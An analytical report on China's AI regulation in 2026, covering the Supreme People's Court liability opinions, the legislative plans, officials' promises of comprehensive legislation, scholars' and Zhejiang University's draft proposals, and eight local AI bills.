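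Those rules are poorly suited to the new risks agents pose. An agent can pay the wrong supplier or delete a customer's records without producing any banned content. A keyword list will not stop these mistakes, and the customer's main remedy is to sue.

### The Supreme People's Court on liability

On 7 September 2026 the Supreme People's Court issued 24 articles of guidance on AI disputes. In the court's *最高法发布《关于依法审理涉人工智能纠纷案件的意见》* (2026), officials acknowledged that China had no dedicated AI law and said the court had therefore tried to make full use of existing laws, including the Civil Code and the Copyright Law. 新京报's *最高法为AI划红线，划出创新的确定性* (2026) pointed out that judges cannot refuse a case just because the legislature has not dealt with AI, so they had little choice.

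Article 3 makes fault the general basis of liability. The injured person must normally show that the developer, provider or user of an AI system failed to take proper care. Judges apply a stricter standard only where a law already provides one. To assess fault, they consider how autonomous and transparent the system was, how it was used, what risks it posed, and what the parties could have foreseen and prevented.

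Under the approach described in *规则转译* (Sun Haoliang, 2026), the provider of a medical chatbot owes more care than the provider of an ordinary chatbot because the setting is riskier, but a patient who is told to take a dangerous dose still has to prove fault. If a self-driving car injures someone, product liability applies, so the victim has to show a defect in the car but not that the manufacturer was careless.

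According to Zhao, in *China sets a judicial benchmark for AI disputes*, the court made this choice to avoid excessive liability while the industry was at an early stage. Shen Weixing, who directs an institute on AI and law at Tsinghua University, told 央视新闻's *新闻1+1丨人工智能纠纷案件，有了裁判“标尺”！* (2026) that the main controversy in drafting was whether rules would obstruct innovation. Shen added that not developing was the greatest insecurity. Wang Hongyu had said almost the same thing two years earlier.

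Fault liability is hard on victims because the company usually holds the logs and training records that would prove its fault. The opinions try to compensate for this by letting the judge accept one side's account of what electronic data would show when the other side controls the data and refuses without good reason to hand it over. They also require a developer that denies copyright infringement to produce evidence of where its training data came from and how it trained and ran the model.

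Article 7 adapts the existing notice rule for websites to cover false or harmful output. If a chatbot falsely accuses someone of a crime, that person can notify the provider, giving initial evidence and proof of identity. The provider must then promptly stop the model from generating the claim, or pay for the harm that follows. The person does not have to supply a link, as they would for a web page, because the content may not exist until a user asks for it. Members of the court's adjudication committee said in 人民法院报's *技术不是“免责牌”，人工智能提供者需承担更多社会责任* (2026) that, even without a notice, judges might still hold a company liable if it ignored an obvious infringement.

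The opinions also provide for civil liability for some conduct covered by the CAC's rules. For example, the recommendation provisions set no penalty for unreasonable price discrimination by algorithm, but the court tells judges to hold a business liable if such discrimination harms customers.

### Open-source developers

The court treats developers more leniently if they publish their software for others to use and modify. In disputes over open-source AI software, judges should consider the type of licence, any restrictions on use, the safety measures and how much the developer disclosed, and reduce liability where appropriate. If a developer provides some of the code modules for AI software free of charge and publicly explains their functions and safety risks, a judge "may" find that the developer is not liable when someone else uses the modules and infringes another person's rights.

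The drafters give two reasons in their commentary, which 第一财经's *最高法明确涉AI知产纠纷案件审理规则，专家详解* (2026) summarises. A developer that gives software away earns nothing from the licence, and it generally cannot control what others do with the code. The first reason is weaker for a large company that releases a free model to attract customers to its paid services.

Well-known Chinese models may not qualify for the exemption. In *最高院出台新规*, the lawyer You Yunting (2026) read the licences of DeepSeek-R1, GLM-5.3, Kimi-K3 and Qwen3.8-27B and found disclaimers of liability but no explanation of functions or risks. You Yunting expects developers to rewrite these texts. But the clause requires only a public explanation, which need not be in the licence, so a developer could argue that a technical report or model description is enough. It is also unclear whether "code modules" include complete model weights,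 which are what these companies mainly release.

The exemption does not change the filing requirement. A company that offers an unfiled open-source model to the public must still file it, even if a court would excuse the model's original developer from paying damages.

### Why a court cannot reorganise the regulators

The opinions can fill gaps in liability because the Civil Code already contains broad concepts such as fault, harm and necessary measures. Judges must interpret these concepts in every new kind of case, and the Supreme People's Court can tell them how to do so consistently, but it cannot write the missing law. Zhao classifies the opinions as a judicial policy document, which ranks below a formal judicial interpretation. A judge can use them in reasoning about a case, but the decision must rest on a law such as the Civil Code.

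Administrative duties come from specific rules rather than broad concepts of this kind. A company has to file because a rule requires it to submit particular papers to a particular office. In a suit between a user and a chatbot company, a judge cannot merge two filings, set a deadline for the CAC's review or move supervision from one ministry to another. Even when a company sues a regulator, a judge who declines to apply a ministry rule does so only for that case, and the rule stays in force for everyone else. Under the Legislation Law, the Supreme People's Court must refer the matter to the NPC Standing Committee if a law needs further definition or new circumstances require a new basis for applying it.

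The two systems affect each other. A judge deciding whether a companion app took enough care can consider whether it followed the CAC's measures on users in distress, much as the Guangzhou Internet Court used the generative AI measures in the Ultraman case. A filing number may help to show care, but it does not prove that the company was careful when the harm occurred.

The court also did not decide whether AI-generated content can qualify for copyright or whether developers may train models on copyrighted works without permission. Li Jian, who heads the court's intellectual property division, told 中国青年报 (*最高法发布首部涉人工智能司法裁判规则文件*, 2026) that opinions had differed too widely during drafting. Supporters of free use for training compared training to human learning and argued that developers could not realistically negotiate with so many copyright holders. Opponents replied that a model can reproduce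 works or compete with them, and that commercial and non-commercial training deserve different treatment. They also argued that current fair use rules do not cover training; if they are right, only legislators can permit it.

### The case for a single law after these changes

These instruments made a single law less urgent. By September 2026 the authorities had used them to address the harms that attracted the most public attention, including cloned faces, emotional dependence on chatbots and false statements by language models. Zhi supports making separate rules first because they can fit very different industries, while a comprehensive law written too early might have to rely on vague principles to cover everything. Article 20 of the Cybersecurity Law is a fair example of that danger. Zhi would wait until legislators understand how AI develops, how industries use it and how the existing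 rules work.

But each addition also made the system harder to follow, which strengthens the case for legislation to coordinate it. A companion app may now need one assessment because of its influence on public opinion, another because of its emotional design or number of users, and an ethics review because of the research behind it. These procedures use different tests and sometimes involve different authorities. The waiver in the ethics measures shows that officials can remove individual overlaps, but they have to do so again with each new set of rules.

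Many of the remaining gaps could be closed without a comprehensive law. Legislators could settle the training question in the Copyright Law and add pre-launch testing of AI models to the Cybersecurity Law, alongside the existing tests for network equipment. It is much harder to use such amendments to give all the rules the same definitions of developer and provider, or to decide which regulator receives a company's documents when several have a claim to them.

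## March–November 2026: the commitment to comprehensive legislation

Ministries kept adding narrow rules in 2026, while senior officials began to promise general legislation. The main commitment came on 11 May, when the State Council and the NPC Standing Committee published their legislative work plans for the year. The State Council made a stronger promise on AI than it had a year earlier, but it did not put an AI law on any of its lists of bills.

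### The sentence in the State Council's plan

The commitment is part of one sentence in the plan's introduction. Legal Daily quotes the original Chinese, in which the State Council promises to improve AI governance and "speed up comprehensive legislation for the healthy development of AI" (加快推进人工智能健康发展综合性立法). In 2025 it promised only to "advance legislative work" on the subject. An amendment like the AI article in the Cybersecurity Law would have satisfied the 2025 wording, but it would hardly count as comprehensive legislation. However, the State Council wrote "legislation" (立法) rather than "law" (法), which leaves open what form it will take.

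The same sentence also commits the State Council to speeding up work on legislation that regulates key uses of AI and legislation that protects what it calls the common elements of AI: data, computing power, algorithms, property rights, cybersecurity and supply chain security.

English versions differ on one of these elements. China IP Law Update's *China State Council’s 2026 Legislative Work Plan* (2026) has "intellectual property rights", while MLex's *China State Council puts AI, cybersecurity legislation on 2026 agenda* (2026) has "data property rights". To a developer, the first would suggest copyright in training material, and the second would suggest who may sell or profit from a collection of data. The Chinese word, 产权, means property rights in general and is broad enough to cover both.

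Some projects elsewhere in the plan already fit this promise. The revision of the Road Traffic Safety Law would regulate self-driving cars, a key use of AI. The State Council is also preparing to revise the implementing regulations of the Copyright Law. Article 24 of that law allows administrative regulations to add exceptions to copyright, so the State Council could use the revision to let developers train models on protected works without waiting for an AI law. However, the plan gives only the revision's title, and officials may have other changes in mind.

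### Where AI stands in the two plans

The State Council lists 14 draft laws that it plans to submit to the NPC Standing Committee in 2026 and names the department or departments responsible for drafting each one. It lists another 28 as in preparation. China IP Law Update translates both lists in full, and neither includes an AI law. The State Council also plans to make or revise 24 administrative regulations, none of which mentions AI in its title. No department therefore has a public assignment to finish an AI bill by a particular date.

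The revision of the Trademark Law is missing from these lists because the Standing Committee was already reviewing it. The committee has no AI bill before it, so the AI law must be absent for another reason. The State Council was also willing to restore a title it had dropped. The pharmacists law left its lists in 2025 along with the AI law, then returned by name in 2026.

The NPC Standing Committee's plan lists AI as a preparatory project. This category includes 22 laws listed by title and four subjects without titles: the fiscal and tax system, support for agriculture, online violence and the healthy development of AI. The committee asks "the relevant parties" to research and draft the legislation promptly, and will schedule reviews "as circumstances allow" (视情). The Council of Chairpersons approved the plan in principle on 24 December 2025 and revised it on 20 April 2026, but did not move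 AI to a firmer category.

| Project | State Council plan | Drafter named | NPC Standing Committee plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Road Traffic Safety Law (revision) | For submission in 2026 | Public security ministry | First review in 2026 |
| Lawyers Law (revision) | For submission in 2026 | Justice ministry | Preparatory |
| Telecommunications Law | In preparation | None | Preparatory |
| Pharmacists Law | In preparation | None | Preparatory |
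| AI | Introduction only | None | Preparatory, without a title |

The State Council's lists are a better guide to timing than the legislature's plan. Five of the 14 bills the State Council planned to submit in 2026, including the Lawyers Law revision, are only preparatory projects in the legislature's plan. The Lawyers Law revision moved quickly, but it had a drafter and a place on the submission list. An AI law had neither, so the revision's speed gives little reason to expect an AI bill as quickly.

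Both plans allow for projects they don't list. The State Council's plan permits additions that are urgently needed to develop "new productive forces" or protect national security, as well as any others that the State Council or the Party's Central Committee assigns. An AI bill would easily qualify, since Chinese officials and state media regularly present AI as a source of these forces. The legislature's plan has a similar clause, so neither plan would prevent the Party leadership from moving ahead with the law if it decided the law was urgent.

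Without such a decision, the next sign of progress would be a named draft in the plans for 2027. If the State Council listed an AI law for submission, a first review that year would be realistic. If it listed the law only as in preparation, the review would probably come later, and the next Standing Committee might conduct it, since the present term ends in 2028. If the Council of Chairpersons keeps to last year's calendar, it will approve the legislature's 2027 plan in principle in late December 2026, but the public will not see the plan until spring.

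An AI bill also has to compete with other bills for drafters' time. Wu Zeng, a vice minister of justice, said at a press conference on 27 May that the State Council had submitted 60 bills to the Standing Committee between 2021 and 2025, or 12 a year on average. It already had 14 to submit in 2026.

### The legal status of the May plan

The May plan sets out work for officials and is neither an AI law nor a draft of one. The State Council addressed it to provincial governments and to its own ministries, commissions and agencies (Table.Media, *State Council*, 2026). Like earlier plans, it places no duties on companies.

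A company that mistakenly thought a comprehensive law had replaced the CAC's rules in May might have stopped preparing for the measures on human-like services, which took effect in July. It would still have had to file its models.

Xinhua's *China outlines legislative priorities for 2026* (2026), the official English summary of the two plans, listed laws on road traffic, teachers, healthcare security and childcare, among others, but left out AI. The omission does not make the commitment less real, but it is consistent with a project that was still at an early stage.

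### What officials promised from March to November

| Date | Official | Commitment |
|---|---|---|
| 9 March | Zhao Leji, chairman of the NPC Standing Committee | Step up research on AI legislation |
| 12 March | He Rong, justice minister | Speed up research on AI legislation |
| 27 May | Wu Zeng, vice justice minister | Speed up "researching and advancing" comprehensive AI legislation |
| 31 July | Jiang Yi, spokesman for the state planning agency | Speed up the legislative process for an "AI Law" |
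| 3 November | Wang Ruomeng, deputy head of the planning agency's department for innovation and high technology | Speed up "foundational" comprehensive legislation |

In March, Zhao delivered the Standing Committee's annual work report to the full NPC. According to MLex's *China's top legislature flags AI law research, road traffic revisions*, the committee planned to research AI law, but to revise the road traffic and price laws. It had made much the same promise about AI research in 2025.

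Three days later, according to Xinhua's *Minister* (2026), Justice Minister He Rong told reporters that the government wanted to encourage innovation through better laws while guarding against risks. The statement carries some weight because the justice ministry helps draft legislation, but a minister's timetable is not always reliable. For example, He Rong also said airspace management regulations would come out in 2026, but two months later the State Council listed them only as in preparation.

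The justice ministry's wording on 27 May was more cautious in Chinese than in English reporting. MLex's *China's justice ministry, top court step up AI legislative push* (2026) reported that the ministry would speed up legislation. According to the state broadcaster's Chinese report, Wu used the phrase 研究推进, "research and advance", restoring the word "research", which the State Council had left out of its plan 16 days earlier. Because it came from that ministry, the phrase probably reflects how far the work had got. Officials may well have been writing provisions by then, but Wu did not announce a draft.

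Jiang Yi went furthest in July by naming an "AI Law" (人工智能法), the clearest official sign since 2024 that the government has a single statute in mind. *超30%增速 人工智能成为经济增长的澎湃动力源* (Zhang and Liu, 2026) reports that Jiang promised the law while describing an industry growing by more than 30 percent a year. Jiang also called for systems to monitor AI, warn of risks and respond to emergencies, which Securities Times described as a way to let AI develop both quickly and steadily. Jiang also said the government should deal with AI's effects on employment and the wider economy, according to Hong Kong Economic Journal's *AI法丨發改委:加快立法進程 應對AI衝擊經濟和就業*.

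None of the existing AI rules was written mainly to protect jobs, so a law with that aim would need new provisions. Jiang did not promise any, and governments usually handle unemployment through budgets and training programmes, which do not require an AI law.

Wang Ruomeng gave the most detail about what the legislation would look like. In Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026), Wang pledges to systematically sum up China's experience of AI governance, speed up "foundational and comprehensive" legislation, and build the "four beams and eight pillars" of a system of AI laws and regulations. The last phrase is a common Chinese metaphor based on the frame of a building. It suggests that the new legislation would contain general principles and institutions, and that more detailed laws and rules would be attached to it. But it could also mean several important laws, since Wang applied the metaphor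 to the whole system.

Article 57 of the Legislation Law also uses the words "foundational" and "comprehensive", to describe laws that the legislature may draft itself. Wang Ruomeng may have chosen them only to stress the law's importance, and did not say who would draft it. But if the legislature took over the drafting, it could settle disputes between departments more easily than any one of them could.

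These later statements came from the planning agency, while the CAC wrote or led most of the existing rules. Judging by the agencies' usual priorities, a law drafted under the planning agency might put more emphasis on computing power, data supply and industrial growth than one drafted by the CAC, but this is only a guess. Either way, several departments would have to agree on the text.

### What the statements imply for the existing rules

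None of these officials said the government would repeal the separate AI rules. Their silence is only weak evidence that the rules will survive, because officials rarely announce repeals before they have a draft.

The promises of further specialised legislation are better evidence. In November, as in the May plan, officials promised both comprehensive legislation and improved legislation on data, computing power, algorithms and key uses. They would have little reason to keep making both promises if they wanted a single law to replace everything, so they evidently expect detailed legislation to continue alongside the comprehensive law. They could still move parts of the present rules into that law, and it could contain chapters on algorithms or particular uses.

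Wu's remarks in May also suggest this. Wu praised "small, fast, and nimble" lawmaking and promised comprehensive AI legislation in the same speech, evidently seeing no conflict between the two. Wu also reported that the government had amended 58 laws and regulations and repealed 28 in seven batches in recent years, as part of reforms to government bodies and the business environment. Repealing old rules is thus routine work for the justice ministry, and Wu discussed it publicly without connecting it to AI.

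The plan to "sum up" experience is harder to interpret. Officials could pick out provisions that work, such as filing or labeling requirements, and write them into a law. They could equally conclude that the rules work well enough as ministry rules. Either way, drafters would start from China's existing rules.

Wang Ruomeng also promised safety standards and ethical norms for the whole life cycle of AI, which would include training and internal testing. Standards could partly fill the gap left by the research exemption in the generative AI measures, but only binding rules could require every laboratory to follow them.

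### The revision of the internet information measures

The State Council's plan includes revising its *Measures for the Administration of Internet Information Services* (互联网信息服务管理办法), which date from 2000. The revision could change the AI rules before any AI law exists. Although titled "measures", the Measures are an administrative regulation and so outrank the AI rules. They require a licence for commercial information services and a filing for non-commercial ones, and they list content that no provider may publish.

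Unlike the AI law, this revision has a numbered entry in the plan and named drafters. The drafters are the CAC, the industry ministry and the public security ministry, the three bodies that signed the deep synthesis rule. The State Council can pass the revision on its own, without the reviews a law needs.

The measures matter here because the recommendation and deep synthesis provisions both cite them as part of their legal basis. A revision could affect those provisions in several ways:

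- **Testing before launch.** Unlike a ministry, the State Council could openly require certain online services to pass a security test. The CAC could then point to a clear legal basis for holding those services back.
- **Fines.** The ceiling on fines in ministry rules does not bind the State Council's own regulations. If the revised measures set a larger fine for failing to file an algorithm, it would apply at once, because the recommendation provisions already give priority to penalties in higher-ranking instruments.
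- **Banned content.** If the State Council added a type of synthetic content to its list, for example, the heavy fines in Article 69 of the Cybersecurity Law would cover operators that refused an order to stop transmitting it. A ban in a ministry rule does not have that effect.
- **Scope.** A new definition of "internet information services" could bring more products under the two AI rules or release some.

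The plan gives only the title and the drafters, so it is unclear whether the State Council intends any of these changes. Projects named in the plan can also take years. The CAC published a draft revision of the measures for comment in January 2021, and the project was still on the list more than five years later.

Even an ambitious revision of the measures would not replace an AI law. The measures concern online information services, so they are poorly suited to regulating a laboratory's internal models or a factory's control system. They also cannot change the basic rules of civil liability. But if the revision came first and gave filing a firmer basis, the drafters of an AI law would have less need to rebuild the CAC's system for online services and could focus on the systems it does not cover.

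## July–October 2026: what scholars and local legislatures propose for the existing rules

Central officials promised comprehensive legislation in 2026 but published no text, so the detailed proposals came from scholars and local legislatures. Scholars disagreed about how soon a national law should come and how much of the CAC's system it should take over. Two provinces and six cities were working on their own AI legislation, and one of the cities, Suzhou, finished in September.

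### Zhi Zhenfeng and Dai Xin

On 3 July, Legal Daily asked two scholars what form the legislation promised in May should take. Zhi Zhenfeng of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences favoured continuing to make separate rules for particular problems first, then passing a unified AI law when conditions are ripe. Zhi doubted that an early law could be precise and argued that national drafters could learn from court cases, local regulations and experimental legislation.

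The Supreme People's Court gave an example two months later in its opinions on AI disputes. Shen Weixing of Tsinghua University told 央视新闻 that under the opinions, when a car with driver assistance crashes, the driver and the companies that made and sold the car pay according to their shares of responsibility, or equally if those shares can't be determined. National drafters can watch how lower courts apply this rule before deciding whether to put it in a law.

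Zhi's first priority for the next three to five years was rules on training data and data ownership, because the shortage of rules there holds the industry back most. Other priorities included the higher legal level for algorithm filing and security assessment, which would also cover transparency requirements, and a clearer division of liability between developers, providers and users.

Filing could be given a higher legal level without a unified AI law. The State Council could put it into an administrative regulation, or legislators could add it to the Cybersecurity Law. Zhi's period also ends between 2029 and 2031, after the present Standing Committee's term.

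Dai Xin, vice dean of Peking University Law School, thought legislators should concentrate on a general framework. It would identify the social values and interests that everyone in the AI industry has to take seriously, and settle who decides each regulatory question and by what procedure. Dai also wanted the law to set safety limits while leaving companies some room for trial and error.

The second part could help with overlapping procedures, such as the security assessment and the ethics review that a companion app may need. A law based on Dai's proposal could set out when the CAC and an ethics committee must accept each other's decisions, without rewriting either procedure. Most of the detailed rules could then stay, but some of the departments that issued them might lose powers. Dai did not say which bodies should gain those powers, the issue ministries are most likely to fight over.

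### Should the law come soon?

Zhang Linghan, the best-known of the scholars who wrote the 2024 draft, has also praised the step-by-step approach. In *Progressive AI regulation*, written for China Daily, Zhang (2026) described China as standing out for rapid, targeted responses to concrete problems rather than for one overarching law. Zhang is unlikely to object to such a law in principle, having helped to write a comprehensive draft.

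*中國人工智能立法* (2026), published in June in the Hong Kong journal Twenty-First Century, criticises early regulation more directly. It argues that people who want early, strict and all-round regulation treat very different risks as if they would all arrive together, and overlook differences between stages of the technology, systems and uses. A law built around a list of risks could therefore follow public anxiety instead of what AI can do. The essay accepts that China will draft a law, and is mainly about the principle behind it.

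Other scholars would scale back filing whether or not China passes a comprehensive AI law. Liu Tianlong, for example, sees algorithm filing as a simple record, which leaves officials little room to judge the product itself. This conflicts with Zhi's proposal if raising the legal level of filing also means strengthening the tests that now go with it.

Supporters of a dedicated law see the separate rules as the problem. Wang Yi (2026), in *可信任导向下人工智能立法的目的重构与规范展开*, argues that AI provisions scattered across different laws lack a common purpose, so they leave gaps and duplicate supervision. Wang Yi proposes making trust the purpose of the new law to reconcile efficiency, safety and innovation. This purpose might help judges interpret the law, but drafters would still have to decide which duplicate duties to drop.

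In a December 2025 Legal Daily article, Shi Jianzhong, a senior government adviser and vice president of the China University of Political Science and Law, also urged progress on AI legislation. The article revived the debate over how to regulate AI, according to MLex's *Top China legal adviser calls for advancing AI lawmaking* (2025).

### The Zhejiang University draft

The newest expert draft came from Hangzhou, home of Alibaba and DeepSeek. On 24 September 2026, Zhejiang University's law school and three research institutes released version 1.0 of their proposed AI law. Red Star News (2026), in *浙大版人工智能法专家建议稿发布 对话孙笑侠*, reported that it has eight chapters and 99 articles, cut from 174 over five rounds of revision. The drafters visited more than 20 AI companies in Hangzhou, as well as leading internet companies, and exchanged views with central ministries. Like the earlier expert drafts,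 it has no official status.

Its central idea is the one set out in the June essay. Sun Xiaoxia, who heads the university's institute for digital law, told Red Star News that the danger does not come from how powerful a machine is. It comes from a poor match between what the system can do, how reliably it thinks and the task people give it. The draft grades these separately:

| Subject of the grade | Main considerations | Grades |
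|---|---|---|
| Capacity to act (能) | Autonomy, reach of its decisions, access to tools, ability to run continuously and to change its surroundings | Assistance; limited automation; high automation; autonomous execution |
| Cognitive maturity (智) | Accuracy, sound estimates of its own confidence, handling of abnormal inputs, explainability, scope for human takeover | Basic; moderate; fairly high; highly controlled |
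| Task (事) | Rights at stake, likelihood and severity of harm, number and vulnerability of people affected, whether the harm is reversible | Low impact; ordinary impact; high impact |

An AI system may be able to carry out a long series of operations alone but not reliably notice when something has gone wrong. Sun argues that looking up its category on a fixed list would not reveal that it is poorly suited to tasks on which someone's safety depends. In medicine, Sun would let AI analyse large numbers of scans but would not leave difficult diagnoses entirely to it. A system that performs badly may still suit simpler work, so it need not be scrapped.

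The draft presumes that a task has high impact if it concerns matters such as health, personal liberty, employment, education, law enforcement or public safety, or if it may significantly affect large numbers of people. It would ban some uses regardless of their grade.

A law on this basis would place the heaviest duties on different products from those the CAC focuses on. Software an employer uses in-house to sort job applications falls outside the generative AI measures, but its task would be presumed high impact under the draft. A public chatbot that only writes poems must complete a filing today, but its task would probably get a low grade unless it had significant effects on a large audience.

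The grading could also become complicated, because the grades produce 48 possible combinations and each assessment would cover a particular version of a system, its use and its setting. A company would have to reassess the system when it or the task changed, which could mean every few weeks for some developers. Sun admits that the team still has to work out how to test cognitive maturity, how large a mismatch has to be before it counts, and how an assessment would affect liability under existing law. Testing cognitive maturity is probably the hardest of these, because officials could not apply the principle consistently without a test that gives similar results for similar systems.

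Companies have complained about repeated compliance work, too many procedures before launch and a heavy burden on small firms. Scholars interviewed for Caixin's *浙大版人工智能法建议稿出炉 如何为AI划定法律边界* (2026) said the Zhejiang University draft offers solutions to all three problems and specific protection for users' rights. Caixin adds that the drafters tried to answer some disputed questions: whether a developer may train a model on an illustrator's work without permission, how far a provider is liable for a model's errors, and how the victim of a face-swapped video can gather evidence and seek redress.

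How much relief small firms would get depends on what happens to the existing procedures. Sun spoke to Red Star News about graded market entry but not about the CAC's registers. A small firm could save months if the new assessment replaced the CAC's security assessment for most services, but it would have another report to write if both were required.

### Eight local bills and their progress

The Legislation Law lets local congresses act before the national legislature does, except on matters reserved to national laws. Shenzhen and Shanghai used this power to pass AI regulations in 2022, and a larger group has now followed. Zhang Shuning, Zhang Xuan and Li Xiaoling (2026), in *AI立法地方探路*, surveyed the eight new bills for the state-run weekly Outlook in October. With later news from Jiangsu and Suzhou, they stood as follows in early December:

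| Place | Latest known stage | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| Suzhou (city) | Passed 1 September; approved by the province 30 September | In force since 1 December |
| Jiangsu (province) | Second review began 30 November; sent to the full provincial congress 2 December | Vote due in early 2027 |
| Guangzhou (city) | Revised after two reviews; still awaiting the third in mid-October | Third review and vote, originally planned for October |
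| Nanjing (city) | First review in June | Second review |
| Wuxi (city) | First review completed by October | Second review |
| Xiamen (city) | First review completed by October | Second review |
| Hangzhou (city) | Public consultation ended 27 August | First review |
| Guangdong (province) | Public consultation held between July and September | First review |

Nanjing's and Wuxi's bills may have moved further. Cities in Jiangsu need the province's approval for their regulations, and 新华日报, the provincial Party newspaper, reported that 18 regulations were awaiting approval when the provincial standing committee met on 30 November. The committee approved regulations from Nanjing and other cities two days later, but the report in 交汇点新闻 did not give their titles.

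Jiangsu's AI bill is going to the full provincial congress for a vote, which is unusual. A provincial standing committee can pass most regulations itself, but the Legislation Law requires the full congress to vote on especially important local matters. Jiangsu's committee told the public in August that the congress would vote on the bill, 紫牛新闻 reported, so this was not a late decision to slow it down.

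### What happens to the national duties

Outlook reports that the bills bring together rules on security assessment, ethics review, algorithm filing and content labelling, which companies now must look up in several national texts. The drafts from Jiangsu, Wuxi and Hangzhou also require providers of generative AI to use technical measures against illegal content, review what their services produce and deal with emergencies.

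This makes the duties easier to find but does not merge the procedures. A company still files with the CAC and follows its rules. Companies in Jiangsu were already filing without a provincial AI regulation. By the end of June 2026, they had completed filings for 92 large models (26 more than at the end of 2025) and 402 algorithms (119 more), according to 紫牛新闻's *上半年江苏人工智能产业营收2431亿元，“人工智能＋”行动正改变你我生活* (2026).

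Guangzhou's bill would help companies work within the existing system by setting up a guidance centre for model filing, testing and technical adaptation, 羊城晚报 reported in August. A small developer that cannot afford a specialist lawyer might benefit more from this than from having all its duties listed in one text. The bill would also ban some conduct outright, such as running self-driving or medical assistance systems without an effective way for people to intervene.

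Restating a duty in a local regulation can give it more force in suits against the government, because ministry rules bind judges less than local regulations do in those cases. If Jiangsu's regulation spelled out the duty to label AI-generated content, a court there could rely on that text directly. If it only told companies to follow national provisions, the court would still need the CAC's measures for the details.

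Local legislators can also add penalties to national rules that lack them. In Jiangsu, the provincial congress's finance committee has proposed adding a provision on advertising to a separate bill against unfair competition. Businesses would have to label AI-generated advertising as national rules require, and officials would treat an advertisement with a missing or unclear label as false or misleading, 紫牛新闻 reported on 30 November. National competition law already punishes misleading advertising, so this would give officials a penalty that the labelling measures lack. It would apply only to commercial promotion.

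### New provisions in the local bills

Some of the bills cover decisions about people, which the CAC's rules mostly don't address. Jiangsu's draft would give people a right to an explanation they can understand of algorithmic decisions that affect them in fields such as healthcare, finance, the courts and public administration. The CAC's recommendation provisions already require an explanation when an algorithm greatly affects a user, but a patient or loan applicant may never have used the software that assessed them.

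Hangzhou's draft would require officials to disclose the basic logic and main parameters of any algorithm that helps them make public decisions, and to keep records of the whole process. Someone refused a benefit could then find out how the algorithm contributed to the decision.

The Nanjing and Hangzhou bills would also have labour departments monitor AI's effects on employment. Hangzhou's draft aims to stop employers from using AI as a pretext for abusive dismissals or for avoiding their duties to workers. Dong Yulan, who heads the AI division of the city's planning commission, told Outlook that the clauses were meant to signal that technical progress must not harm workers. This suggests that the clauses' main value may be political, at least until the city adds detailed measures.

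Hangzhou's most ambitious provisions concern open-source software and training data. The draft has a chapter on open source that covers communities, licences and compliance certification. 每日商报 also lists a mechanism to exempt open-source data from liability. Another clause would "moderately" widen the scope for using copyrighted works in training while protecting lawful rights. However, a city cannot create an exception to copyright, because that requires a law or an administrative regulation. Hangzhou could fund licensed datasets or advise companies on obtaining permission, but artists could still sue companies that use their work without it.

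Much of the rest is industrial policy. In July, Cai Jianfeng, the head of Jiangsu's industry department, told the provincial standing committee that companies found computing power too expensive, data hard to get and skilled staff hard to keep. 新华日报's *“词元”首次写入江苏省地方性法规* (2026) reports that the draft addresses these problems through affordable public computing and better public datasets. The draft also promotes trade in tokens, the small units of text or other data that models process and companies often charge for.

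One of the 61 articles in Suzhou's new regulation supports "one-person companies", in which a single founder uses AI for work that would otherwise need staff. 新华日报's *江苏首部人工智能专项地方性法规出台* (2026) describes this as the first such provision in a local regulation in China. Xiamen would send AI advisers to work on site with businesses, and Guangzhou plans a citywide platform for sharing computing power, 大洋网 reported. Carrying out provisions like these depends more on money and staff than on legal authority.

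### How the bills differ from the 2022 regulations

The new bills build on the first two regulations. Jiangsu borrowed its definition of the AI industry from Shanghai and Shenzhen because no national law had one. The Shenzhen regulation has seven chapters. It moves from research to infrastructure, applications and industry support, and covers governance just before the final provisions. Nanjing's draft, as 紫牛新闻 described it in June, also has seven chapters and puts safety governance in the same place.

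The new bills also keep the way Shenzhen and Shanghai graded risk, but tie the grade more closely to how people use a system. High-risk applications need a prior assessment and risk warnings, while for the others it is enough to disclose information first and control problems afterwards. Nanjing and Hangzhou would also let companies test technology with uncertain risks within set limits, in what is known as a regulatory sandbox.

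The 2026 bills differ from the 2022 regulations mainly in how much they regulate. Wen Yuheng of the China University of Political Science and Law told Outlook that the 2022 regulations aimed to help the industry get established, when the public had not yet noticed large models. The CAC's generative AI measures and the ethics review rules did not yet exist. The 2026 bills still have "promotion" in their titles, but contain firmer and more specific safety duties.

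A 2022 Shenzhen regulation required the city government to publish lists of possible uses for AI. The city's congress later inspected the results and found that officials sometimes put more effort into publishing the lists than into getting anyone to use the technology. The city took up the congress's recommendations in later policies. A national law that obliges ministries to promote AI could run into the same problem.

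### What a national drafter could learn

*Artificial Intelligence “Law(s)” in China* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes how rules for self-driving cars and financial AI moved from local trials to national standards. Local trials suit self-driving cars because a city can confine the cars to certain roads and count the accidents. A chatbot company in Hangzhou has users all over the country, so it is much harder to tell what effect the city's rules have had, or to compare the results with those in a city with different rules.

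Wen sees the similarities between the bills as a sign of growing agreement that could guide a national law. The bills do suggest that local officials expect to combine industrial support with regulation and see no need to abolish the CAC's procedures first. But their drafters worked from the same ministry rules and earlier regulations, and the Zhejiang University team researched two Hangzhou bills, including the AI one, while writing its own draft. The bills might therefore resemble each other even if their shared approach works badly.

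Local legislatures also cannot settle the questions that most need a national law. People interviewed by Outlook named liability, citizens' rights, regulation across regions and international rules as matters for national legislators. A provincial congress cannot rewrite the basic rules of civil liability or reorganise the central ministries. Shenzhen has somewhat more freedom because special economic zones may depart from some national provisions within their borders. But a company there must still complete the CAC's filing process to offer a generative AI service to the public.

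Suzhou's regulation has only just taken effect, and Jiangsu's could not pass before early 2027. If the State Council submitted an AI bill that year, its drafters could copy a well-written local clause on explanations or public decisions, but they would know little about how it worked in practice. Once a national law took effect, any conflicting local provision would become invalid, and the local congress would have to amend or repeal it.

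## What would happen to the existing rules: three options compared

Officials have not published a draft AI law or said which of the present rules would survive it, so the comparison below is inference. It rests on the legal steps open to the drafters, on how Chinese legislators treated older rules when they passed other major laws, and on what officials have promised since March 2026. There are three main possibilities:

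- **A replacement law** would contain the detailed duties itself, and the three AI rules would end when it took effect.
- **A core law** would take over the duties that the rules share, such as filing, security assessment and labelling. Departments would keep separate rules for the details but rewrite them to fit the law.
- **A framework law** would set principles, divide responsibilities among departments and promise support for the industry. The three rules would continue as they are.

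Under a replacement law, a chatbot company's lawyer would have to read the law and perhaps one implementing regulation. Under a core law, the lawyer would need the law and new versions of the CAC's rules. Under a framework law, the lawyer would need mostly the same rules as today.

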